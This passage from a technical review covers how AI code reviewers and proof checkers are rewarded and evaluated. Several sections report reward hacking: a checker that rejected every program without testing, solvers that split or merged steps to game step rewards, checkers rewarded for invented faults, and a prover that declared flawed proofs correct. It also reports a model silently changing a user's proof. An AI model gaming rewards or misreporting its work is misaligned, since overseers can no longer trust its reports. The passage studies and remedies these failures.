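CIVER correctly distinguished the faulty version from the repaired one in 77% of matched pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Some tables in the paper list pair accuracy between 84% and 89%, so the exact figure is uncertain. A version trained only on "valid" and "invalid" labels scored 50%, which suggests that the model learned to notice repairs from the pairs.

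But comparing two versions of the same code is easier than judging a finding on its own. On AACR-Bench, CIVER ranked a valid finding above an invalid one only about 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the reviewer without it. CIVER still cut false alarms from 2.14 to 1.65 per pull request.

### Counting serious errors more

So far, every fault has counted equally. An assistant that finds four medium faults and misses one critical fault has a recall of 80%, which is misleadingly high if the critical fault could bring down the whole system. Kumar and colleagues therefore weight faults by severity: 4 for critical, 2 for high, 1 for medium and 0.5 for low. With these weights, the assistant gets 4 points out of 8, or 50%.

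They apply these weights to *F1*, a score that combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2PR / (P + R). The weights changed which of two Claude models came out ahead:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Severity-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.486 | 0.293 | 0.365 | 0.485 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.558 | 0.248 | 0.343 | 0.543 |

Haiku reported more findings and caught more faults, but Sonnet did better on the serious ones. The weights are a judgment about how much different errors matter, and a developer could reasonably choose others. Severity should come from the record of the planted error, because a reviewer's own labels are less reliable. In Song's study, models other than Claude labeled 70% of their matched findings major or critical, but also 55% of their false alarms.

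The comparison by Kumar and colleagues also gives a reason to be cautious about planted errors. Haiku's F1 was 0.847 on 100 small programs with planted bugs and 0.066 on 50 real pull requests. The real changes were much longer, with a median of 117 lines instead of 5. Their answer key also came from a program that counted every line the eventual fix removed or changed as a bug, so some of those lines may only have been tidied. The 0.066 is therefore probably too low, but the 0.847 is still a poor guide to how Haiku would do on a large change.

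### How sure to be before reporting a finding

An assistant usually has more suspicions than it should report. In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, set out how OpenAI approached this for the code reviewer in Codex, its coding agent. The reviewer should prefer findings with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

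Suppose a real bug would cost the programmer 60 minutes if it went unnoticed, checking the finding takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10, perhaps on an unnecessary edit. If *p* is the chance that the finding is correct, it is worth reporting when

60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) > 0,

which means that *p* must exceed 15/70, or about 21%. The assistant should therefore report this bug even if it is probably wrong. A correct remark about style that would save 3 minutes is never worth reporting, because it takes 5 minutes to check.

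More generally, if a finding saves *S* minutes, takes *V* to verify and costs *F* when false, the threshold is (V + F) / (S + F). Changing the numbers moves it a long way:

| Finding | Saved | To verify | False alarm | Report if P(correct) exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 min | 5 min | 10 min | 21% |
| Same bug, with an input that triggers it | 60 min | 1 min | 10 min | 16% |
| Security hole | 600 min | 5 min | 10 min | 2.5% |
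| Style remark | 3 min | 5 min | 10 min | Never |

Good evidence lowers the threshold because it makes a finding quicker to check. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) recalled rejecting comments on her own code and discovering, after an hour of investigating, that Codex was right. A finding that saves an hour is not worth reporting if it takes an hour to check, even if it is certain to be correct. The Claude reviewers in the Django study mostly avoided this problem because 216 of their 232 rejections included a concrete input and its output, or a command and its result.

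The formula requires a realistic value for P(correct), which a model may not have. Developers can estimate it by grouping past findings by the model's stated confidence and calculating what fraction of each group was real. They can also raise or lower the reporting threshold with instructions. OpenAI's instructions ranged from reporting only "the most critical and certain breaking issues" to sharing as many findings as possible.

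OpenAI chose precision for its users and accepted that the reviewer would miss more bugs. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms, so it ends up catching no bugs. Code authors at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for changes that Codex had written by itself and 53% for human-written changes.

These rates are only a rough guide to precision, because an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. They don't conflict with a threshold of 21%, because that threshold applies to the least certain comment worth making, and most comments should be well above it.

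OpenAI takes the opposite approach for the automated checks that supply rewards when it trains models to write code. It prefers these checks to catch as many mistakes as possible, because no programmer has to read each alarm and the checks can use extra information about the task. False alarms can still do harm when a model acts on them. In one of CIVER's tests, a coding agent solved 61% of 121 problems without a review, 93% with accurate reviews, and only 53% with false ones. A reward that often punishes correct code could do similar harm, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that an oversensitive checker may make a model overcautious.

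### When missing a fault costs more

Precision matters less when one missed fault can do great damage. At the 2.5% threshold for a security hole, a reader who checks about 40 false alarms to find one real hole still breaks even. That assumes the reader checks them all with the same care, which few people would do, but a security team might accept ten false alarms for each real hole.

Shen and colleagues make a similar argument about AI reviewers that decide which code a project accepts. They think accepting a wrong fix is usually worse than rejecting a correct one. But at every setting, their reviewers accepted at least 45% of the wrong fixes and rejected at most 20% of the correct ones. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, since for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the tests checked.

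Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong fix, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. If the models had rejected those fixes, they would have stopped 64% of the wrong fixes instead of 41%, without finding any more defects. Rejecting fixes over such concerns would probably block some correct ones too. But a programmer who saw only "pass" wouldn't learn about the defect, so the assistant should show these concerns even when it doesn't think they justify a rejection.

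Developers who care more about missed faults should also score their assistants with a version of F1 that gives recall more weight, as Shen and colleagues suggest. One common choice is F2, which is 5PR / (4P + R). On AACR-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a precision of 39.9% and a recall of 10.1% when it worked as an agent that could explore the project. When it saw only the change and its description, its precision was 8.7% and its recall was 42.9%. The agent scores slightly higher on F1 (16% against 14%), but the noisier setup scores twice as high on F2 (24% against 12%).

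An assistant can also search widely and then report selectively. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a system in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, check them to remove false alarms, and rank the rest. The share of pull requests at Anthropic that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, although this doesn't show how many of the comments were right. An example in Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop* limits each review to five minor remarks and reports only the number of any others, so the programmer can decide whether to ask for them.

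## Rewarding evidence that a program can test

Outcome supervision is the simplest way to train a checker once a developer has a set of programs known to be right or wrong, but it can reward a model that never looks for a fault. A counterexample is better to reward because another program can test it, without a person or a judge model.

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train ARBITER, a model that judges solutions to competitive programming problems. Contestants write programs that must give the right output for every input the rules allow, within limits on time and memory. The official judge runs the program on hidden tests and returns a verdict or a score, but usually not the input that caused a failure.

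### How ARBITER returns a counterexample

ARBITER began as a fairly small Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. It receives a problem and one program, and it can write and run its own tests in an isolated environment. It then submits a verdict, a written diagnosis, and a *generator*, a short Python program that prints one input. The verdict is either "Accepted" or a type of failure, such as a wrong answer or a program that takes too long. ARBITER leaves the generator empty when the verdict is "Accepted" or a failure to compile, since a program that doesn't compile can't run on any input.

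A generator is more practical than the input itself because some faults appear only on huge inputs. In a problem about cows playing a version of rock-paper-scissors, one program looped *c*² times for every group of *c* cows with the same strategy. ARBITER wrote a four-line generator that printed an input of 200,000 cows with identical strategies. Every game was a tie, so the correct answer was zero, but the program would have needed 40 billion steps to compute it and ran out of time.

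To check the submission, a hidden judge runs the program on the official tests to get a reference verdict. It also runs the generator, confirms that the input follows the problem's rules, and compares the program with a reference solution on that input. The counterexample succeeds if the input is legal and the program fails on it. Without the legality check, a model could break many correct programs by giving them letters instead of numbers. ARBITER has no access to the official tests, the reference solution or the judge's result while it works.

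The training set had 20,000 programs that models wrote for 6,145 problems. Of the programs, 3,000 (15%) were correct. Another 7,950 scored between 76 and 99 out of 100 on the official tests, so their bugs were probably subtle. A further 850 didn't compile.

### What happened when only the verdict counted

In one run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the model only for agreeing with the hidden judge about whether to accept each program. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on a separate set of programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model also largely stopped testing, with its average number of tool calls falling from 4.9 per program to below one and the share of attempts without any tool calls rising from 45% to above 70%. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, a model could get an average reward of 0.85 by rejecting every program without reading it.

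The uneven mix of programs may explain much of this failure. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) also rewarded only the final answer, but they gave each model a list of two to five programs and asked it to pick the only correct one. Guessing would be right about 32% of the time on their test sets, which had equal numbers of lists of each length. Their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, picked the correct program 88% of the time on new problems, and 67% of the time when the wrong programs were nearly right.

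A verdict-only reward can therefore train a model to judge programs well if guessing earns little reward. Deng and colleagues report no verdict-only run on a balanced set, so their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the mix. A model trained as in *Aletheia* still returns only its choice, which gives a programmer nothing to test.

### What each part of the evidence earns

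ARBITER's final reward for rejecting a faulty program has five parts:

| What the hidden judge confirms | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program is faulty | 0.05 |
| The generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The input breaks the program | 0.75 |
| ARBITER named the right type of failure | 0.05 |

If the generator crashes, ARBITER earns 0.05. If it prints a legal input that the program handles correctly, ARBITER earns 0.20. If the input makes the program fail, ARBITER earns at least 0.95. The small rewards give the model something to learn from before it can find inputs that make programs fail. Programs that don't compile are an exception, since ARBITER can reject them without a counterexample.

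Correctly accepting a program earns the full 1.00 with no evidence at all. These are the average rewards for a model that guesses, given that 85% of the programs are faulty:

| Strategy | Verdict-only reward | Evidence reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always reject, with no generator | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| Always reject, with a legal input that breaks nothing | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Always accept | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Rejecting every program without checking it was by far the best guessing strategy under the verdict-only reward, but it earns little under the evidence reward. A model could still score 0.17 by attaching any legal input, such as the smallest one the rules allow, but finding inputs that break the programs scores nearly five times as much.

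Always accepting earns 0.15 under either reward. Certifying algorithms can return a witness for both answers, but ARBITER has none for "Accepted", because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

This affects what the model should do when it suspects a fault but can't trigger it. Let *q* be the chance that the program is correct. Accepting earns an average reward of *q*, while rejecting with a legal input that breaks nothing earns 0.20 × (1 − *q*). Accepting has the higher expected reward whenever *q* is above 0.20/1.20, or about 17%. A model that thinks a program is 80% likely to be wrong, but can't find an input that breaks it, does better by accepting it. If a model fully learned to do this, its "Accepted" would mean little more than that it couldn't break the program.

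### Penalizing wrong acceptances

Deng and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty, λ, whenever the model accepted a faulty program. With λ = 0.5, accepting earns *q* − 0.5(1 − *q*) on average, which raises the threshold from 17% to about 41%.

They compared two training runs, one with the penalty and one without, on 630 hard programs, 210 of which were correct. Precision is the share of accepted programs that were correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the model accepted.

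| Penalty | Precision | Recall | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 76.7% | 161 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 81.0% | 62.9% | 132 | 31 |

The penalty prevented 15 wrong acceptances but also 29 right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the use, as with reporting thresholds in deployed code review. Someone about to release a payment system might make that trade, but someone choosing the best of several candidate programs would lose many good ones. The final version of ARBITER has no such penalty.

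### How much better ARBITER became

The researchers tested ARBITER on two sets of programs. USACO-Judge has 900 programs written by people and models, and a third of them are correct. The other set has 1,525 faulty programs from a Chinese programming site, and 1,046 of those had passed the site's standard tests before users found inputs that made them fail.

Without tools, the original Qwen model broke 16.10% of all the faulty programs. With tools it broke 40.61%, and after training it broke 62.67%. Verdict accuracy on USACO-Judge rose from 71.41% to 87.41%. The untrained model's accuracy was only slightly above the 66.7% it would have scored by rejecting every program.

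Training made the model more likely to look for counterexamples and better at finding them. On the hard part of USACO-Judge, it submitted a generator for 92% of the faulty programs, up from 70%. When the generated input was legal, it made the program fail 87% of the time, up from 73%.

Two much larger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did better overall even without tools, breaking 82% and 76% of the faulty programs. But ARBITER's output cost less than half a cent per program, against about 29 cents for GPT-5.5 and $1.13 for Opus 4.8. ARBITER's weak point was still its acceptances, since about one in six of the hard programs it accepted was faulty.

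### Keeping the search short

Rewarding counterexamples also encouraged longer searches. Over 50 training steps, the median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The share of attempts that had to be abandoned rose from 13.6% to 26.6%, nearly always because they ran out of time.

Deng and colleagues responded with a length penalty. The model makes 16 attempts at each program, and an attempt loses 0.6 of its reward if all of these are true:

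- it earned at least 0.9
- at least a quarter of the 16 attempts tied for the highest reward
- it was longer than the upper quartile of those top attempts.

The penalty does not apply to failed attempts or to rare successes on hard programs, where a long search may be necessary. Even so, leaving it on all the time eventually lowered counterexample success from 62.3% to 59.1%, as the median response shrank from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens. The researchers therefore turned it on for 20 steps at a time, then let the model search without it again.

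### The explanation earns nothing

ARBITER received no reward for a correct written diagnosis, only a 0.05 penalty if the diagnosis ran over 1,000 tokens. The hidden judge can run an input but can't check whether an explanation is true, so Deng and colleagues used counterexample success as a stand-in for a correct diagnosis.

Three competitive programmers checked 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses and found 332 (83%) correct. Where ARBITER had supplied a counterexample and the program compiled, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses but only 10.3% of the incorrect or empty ones. A working counterexample is therefore a good sign, though not a guarantee, that the explanation is correct. In 21 of the incorrect diagnoses, ARBITER described the runtime behavior of a program that didn't compile. The audit covered only the trained model, so it doesn't measure whether training improved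 the explanations.

The diagnosis was also more useful than the generator for repairs. The researchers gave two other models ARBITER's verdict with either the diagnosis or the generator, and asked them to fix the program. The diagnosis led to higher scores in ten of twelve comparisons, and adding the generator brought no consistent gain. Of the 163 correct diagnoses that identified a bug, 82% pointed to the code responsible and 54% also explained how to fix it. A developer who wants good explanations as well as working counterexamples would have to reward both, and would need a different kind of scorer for the explanations.

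The reward also doesn't favour inputs that a person can read. Between 66% and 89% of ARBITER's legal inputs were under a kilobyte, depending on the test set, but 7% to 24% were at least a megabyte. Short and long inputs get the same reward if they break the program. A developer training an assistant for people could add a small bonus for shorter inputs.

### Passing the tests does not prove a program correct

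One of ARBITER's shortest counterexamples exposed a bug in a program that had scored 100 on the official tests. The task was to construct a list of numbers that met certain conditions. The program used 0 to mean "no minimum given", although 0 was also a legal minimum. When ARBITER's input called for a list of one number whose minimum was 0, the program reported that no such list existed, even though the list containing only 0 meets those conditions.

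ARBITER earns an extra 0.10 for a valid counterexample to an officially accepted program, so proving the tests wrong earns more reward than agreeing with them. Without a counterexample, it gets full reward for accepting any program the tests accept, including those with bugs that the tests miss.

Such bugs can be common. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 solutions by AI coding agents that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. One model wrote new tests for requirements that a solution might violate and kept only the tests that the reference solution passed. Another model then checked that the task required the tested behaviour. Of the 4,487 solutions, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the resulting tests. A developer who labels programs "correct" because they pass a benchmark's tests may therefore reward a checker for accepting many incorrect programs.

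An assistant can still give useful evidence for accepting a program. In one case, ARBITER compared a program's outputs with those of a slow but simple solution on 100,000 random inputs and found no differences. It then ran the program on a very large input, and the run took 0.088 seconds. A programmer could repeat both tests. But ARBITER would have earned the same reward if it had accepted the program without running anything.

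### Formal proofs as evidence of correctness

Unlike tests, a proof can cover every input. A *formal proof* is written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a proof for human readers skips many obvious steps, while a Lean proof must include them all. If Lean accepts the proof, a reader doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it.

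A program can therefore check a formal proof that a statement is correct, just as it can check a counterexample showing that one is wrong. A developer could fix a statement in advance, ask the model to prove it, and give a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. Guessing would earn almost no reward. The developer would also have to forbid new axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof, and the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap in a proof. Otherwise the model could assume what it was supposed to prove.

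AI systems can now write such proofs for very hard problems. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two formulas for square tables of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. The formulas also differ only in their signs for larger tables. The determinant is easy to compute even for a large table, but nobody knew a fast method for the permanent.

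Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains what Anthropic's proof establishes. Any method that computes the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table using only additions and multiplications needs at least

2^(k (log n)^(4/3))

operations for large *n*, where *k* is some positive constant. This eventually exceeds *n*², *n*¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power of *n*. Trying out methods could never have shown this, because there are infinitely many to rule out. A programmer who wants to show that a program has no failing input faces the same difficulty.

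Anthropic's proof has 73,000 lines of Lean and OpenAI's has 440,000, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Few people will ever read either in full, but Lean has checked every step. Aaronson says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this certifies the proofs well beyond what a mathematics journal would normally require.

### What a person still has to check

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person must check that the statement matches what its author meant. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers a mismatch a bigger concern than bugs in Lean.

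*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the problem with the standard theorem that a continuous function, one whose graph has no jumps, reaches a highest value on a suitable set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1. In a faithful version, there is some *x* where the function is at least as high as it is at every *y*. If the author swaps the order of "some *x*" and "every *y*", the statement is only that for every *y* there is some *x* where the function is at least as high as it is at *y*. That is true of any function, because *x* can be *y* itself. Lean would accept a proof of this statement, and a careless reader might think Lean had verified the theorem.

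A developer who lets a model write its own formal statement therefore encourages it to write one that is easy to prove. A developer could also forget to require that the set contain at least one point. But the resulting statement is false, so the model would fail to prove it and someone would probably investigate.

Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, found a mismatch like the swapped version in a real project. The original theorem needed a single constant that worked in every case, but the Lean version allowed a different constant for each case. The researchers built a tool in which ordinary software checks whether a proof is complete and a language model judges whether the Lean statement matches the original. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, 17.9% of the results labeled fully formalized were not. With GPT-6 Sol, every such label was correct, but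 the tool gave it to only about half of the results that deserved it. These rates are rough, since only 7 of the 98 test items were fully formalized. The researchers recommend that a person confirm each match before relying on it.

A formal proof can also answer a different question from the one the user asked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because when *x* is 0 the original equals 1 and the factored form equals −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. The theorem is true, but a student who had asked "is my proof right?" could have taken Lean accepting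 the new proof as a yes. For that request, the best evidence is the wrong factorization and a value of *x* that exposes it.

Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking its proof. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, but the theorem takes one sentence: no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a comparison program confirmed Claude had proved the theorem as stated in Mathlib, the Lean community's shared library. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard also looked for cheating by having an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, which left him roughly 100 lines to consider.

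Most everyday programs have no such agreed statement, so someone has to write one. Suppose a shop owner wants proof that a program sorts a list of orders by date, and the formal statement requires only that the dates in the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. Lean would accept the proof, so the owner would have to notice that the statement doesn't require the program to keep the orders.

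## Rewarding evidence that another model must judge

Mathematicians write most of their proofs in ordinary language, so a program can't run the proofs or a finding about them, such as "step 4 assumes what the proof is supposed to show". ARBITER's hidden judge could test a counterexample by running the faulty program on it, but someone has to read this finding and think about whether it's right. Experts can't do that for every attempt in a training run, so developers usually use a judge model.

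### Scoring the steps or only the answer

The work began with a simpler choice between outcome supervision and process supervision. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among problems with right answers, how often the reasoning contained a wrong step.

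One version of the model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. The researchers also tested each version with a *reward model*, a model trained to score solutions, to help choose among 96 attempts.

| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
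| Final answers only, plus reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions, plus reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training produced similar answers but quite different reasoning. The last column is noisy because annotators often disagreed about which steps were wrong. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if a step counted as wrong only when both annotators objected to it, and rise to 22.8% if one objection were enough.

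Uesato and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that reward models trained only on final-answer labels agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the final-answer labels. Training the solver against one of these reward models cut the rate of wrong steps to 5.5% without using any step labels. The researchers warned that this might be specific to GSM8K.

Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found that process supervision also led to clearly better answers. The OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 and a harder set of problems called MATH. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, not the solver, and then used the reward model to pick the best of many solutions to each problem.

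The reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. Ten steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.82, but lowering one of them to 0.30 reduces it to 0.25. The reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and it beat a reward model trained on final answers however many solutions they had to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers.

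Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. Lightman and colleagues then trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using labels from their large one. Step labels again produced better reward models at every amount of data.

The two studies disagree about how the type of supervision affects final answers, but not about how it affects reasoning. To explain the difference, Lightman and colleagues point to their stronger model, harder problems and much larger supply of human feedback (Uesato and colleagues had about 10,000 step labels). They also think the MATH dataset may exaggerate the main weakness of outcome supervision, which is that a solution with wrong reasoning still gets a good label if its answer is right.

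### From step scores to written critiques

A reader can use a low score on step 6 to see where to look, but not what is wrong. Newer checkers write a critique before they judge each step, a change that Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trace in *ScalePRM*. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that the older scorers typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than models that wrote critiques. Step-by-step checking has also spread beyond mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to laboratory protocols, with a judgment and an error type for each step and a separate judgment of the whole protocol.

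Human labels are expensive, so Rahman and colleagues had a model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. A checker trained on these labels scored 67.5 out of 100 on a benchmark for finding the first wrong step. When the labelling model was shown the correct final answer, the checker's score fell to 66.4, because seeing the answer made the labelling model tend to approve flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly.

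A checker that explained each judgment scored 65.7 at finding the first wrong step, slightly worse than the checker that gave no explanations. But a solver trained on the explaining checker's verdicts reached 41.1% on three competition-level test sets, compared with 34.0% for a solver trained on the other checker's verdicts.

Paying for individual steps caused trouble of its own. One of the rewards that Rahman and colleagues tried was

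0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × (1 if the checker accepts the solution, otherwise 0).

Suppose a solution has four steps, one of them wrong, and the checker rejects it. It earns 0.4 times the fraction of steps that are correct, which is 0.4 × 3/4, or 0.30. If the solver splits the three correct steps into 27 trivial ones, the solution earns 0.4 × 27/28, or 0.39, with the same mistake. Solvers learned to do this. Under another formula, which divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, they learned to put the whole solution into one step.

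### Full reward for an invented fault

Written critiques also need to be checked. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, faced this problem while training a model to check proofs. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that called for proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

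The checker read a problem and a proof, wrote an analysis listing any faults, and gave its own score. At first its reward was

format × score accuracy.

The format term was 1 if the reply contained an analysis and a score in the required layout, and 0 otherwise. Score accuracy was 1 − |checker's score − experts' score|, so a checker that gave 0.5 to a proof worth 0 earned half the reward.

Nothing in this formula depends on whether the faults exist. A checker could give a bad proof the 0 it deserved, blame a step that was perfectly sound, and collect everything. Shao and colleagues call the remedy *meta-verification*, which means checking whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians graded a set of the checker's analyses, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. The reward became

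format × score accuracy × meta-verification.

The meta-verifier gives 0 if every reported fault is unfounded, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if all the faults are well founded, the wording is accurate and the score follows from them. The terms are multiplied, so a zero on any one of them makes the product zero.

Here is how the change affects a proof with fatal errors in steps 3 and 7, if the meta-verifier makes no mistakes:

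| Faults the checker reports | Its score | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 3 and 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 3 only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 3, plus an invented fault in step 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| An invented fault in step 5 only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before, so checking only the scores would have missed the improvement. However, the meta-verifier that gave the 0.96 rating also supplied the reward, so some of the rise could come from analyses that suit it particularly well. Shao and colleagues report no equivalent rating from mathematicians.

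The second row of the table shows a bigger gap. The new reward measures precision, so a checker that stops after one fatal error loses no reward. If an analysis reports no faults, the meta-verifier's instructions also require it to accept the analysis's treatment of errors as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious ones. Only the score term penalizes a checker that misses every error, as in the last row. Someone who wants to repair the proof would also need to know about the error in step 7, and a developer who wants to reward finding it needs a list of the real faults to compare with the checker's analysis.

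### Paying a model to admit its proof is wrong

Shao and colleagues also used the checker to train a model that writes proofs. When they asked this model to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. So they rewarded the assessment too:

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-analysis score.

The reward is the sum of a proof score, which the checker supplies, and a self-analysis score. The self-analysis score is the accuracy of the score the model gives its own proof, multiplied by a meta-verification grade for the faults it lists. The reward is zero if the reply breaks the required format.

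| Proof | What the model reports | Proof part | Self-analysis part | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No faults | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Correct | An invented fatal fault | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Minor error | The real error | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Minor error | No faults | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Wrong | The real fatal fault | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | No faults | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that admits a fatal fault in its proof gets a reward of 0.24, and repairing the fault raises the reward to 1. If the weights were swapped, admitting the fault would earn 0.76, and the model would have little incentive to repair the proof.

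What should a model do if it isn't sure? Let *p* be the chance that its proof is correct, and suppose that otherwise the proof is fatally flawed. Let *m* be the chance that the model can name the real fault if there is one. Reporting no faults earns *p* on average. Reporting a fatal fault earns 0.76*p* + 0.24(1 − *p*)*m*. Reporting no faults therefore pays better whenever

p > m / (1 + m).

A model that can always name the fault should declare the proof correct only if it is more than 50% sure. For a model that can name the fault only a quarter of the time, the threshold falls to 20%. ARBITER's reward has the same weakness, because a model that suspects an error it can't identify does better by not reporting it. The 0.24 cancels out of the calculation, so changing the weights wouldn't help. A developer could instead give partial credit for a reply such as "I think step 6 may fail, but I can't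 show it".

With a lot of computing time, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition on which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded those proofs. When the model didn't completely solve a problem, it typically identified real faults in its own attempt.

### Labelling new proofs without people

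As the proof writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find and the mathematicians took longer to label them. Shao and colleagues replaced them with this procedure:

1. The checker analyses each new proof several times, independently.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives several opinions. The analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. The researchers look at the analyses that gave the lowest score. If enough of these are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
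4. If no reported fault survives in any analysis, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases they discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose three of eight analyses score a proof 0 because step 6 may divide by zero, and the researchers require two valid analyses to label it 0. If the meta-verifier confirms two of the three, the proof gets that label even though other analyses found no error. A majority vote among the eight could have passed the proof.

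This procedure produced all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they don't give an agreement rate.

The risk is in step 4, because the analyses all come from one model and may miss the same flaws. If each analysis had an independent 20% chance of finding a certain flaw, eight analyses would all miss it 17% of the time, and 64 would all miss it less than once in a million. Analyses that tend to miss the same flaws would all fail more often than that. When they do, the flawed proof gets the label 1, and the next round of training trains the checker to accept it.

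### Comparing faults with experts' notes

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) give their judge a firmer basis in expert annotations of 888 proofs that models had written for university mathematics problems. The annotators, who had doctoral-level training, marked the first fatal error and any recoverable ones, and suggested corrections. They covered the whole proof because the first error in a model's proof is often trivial and the fatal one comes later. Lightman and colleagues had labelled solutions only as far as the first wrong step.

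In the benchmark, a model must accept or reject each proof and explain why. A judge model compares the explanation with the experts' notes and checks whether it covers the errors they found. This partly closes the gap in DeepSeek's reward, because a checker can now lose credit for leaving out an error.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with sound reasons |
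|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons, so a user could get the right verdict and still waste time on the wrong step. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only about half as many bad proofs, but its reasons were sound for 92% of those it rejected. Which model is more useful depends on whether missed faults or false leads do more harm. All four models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

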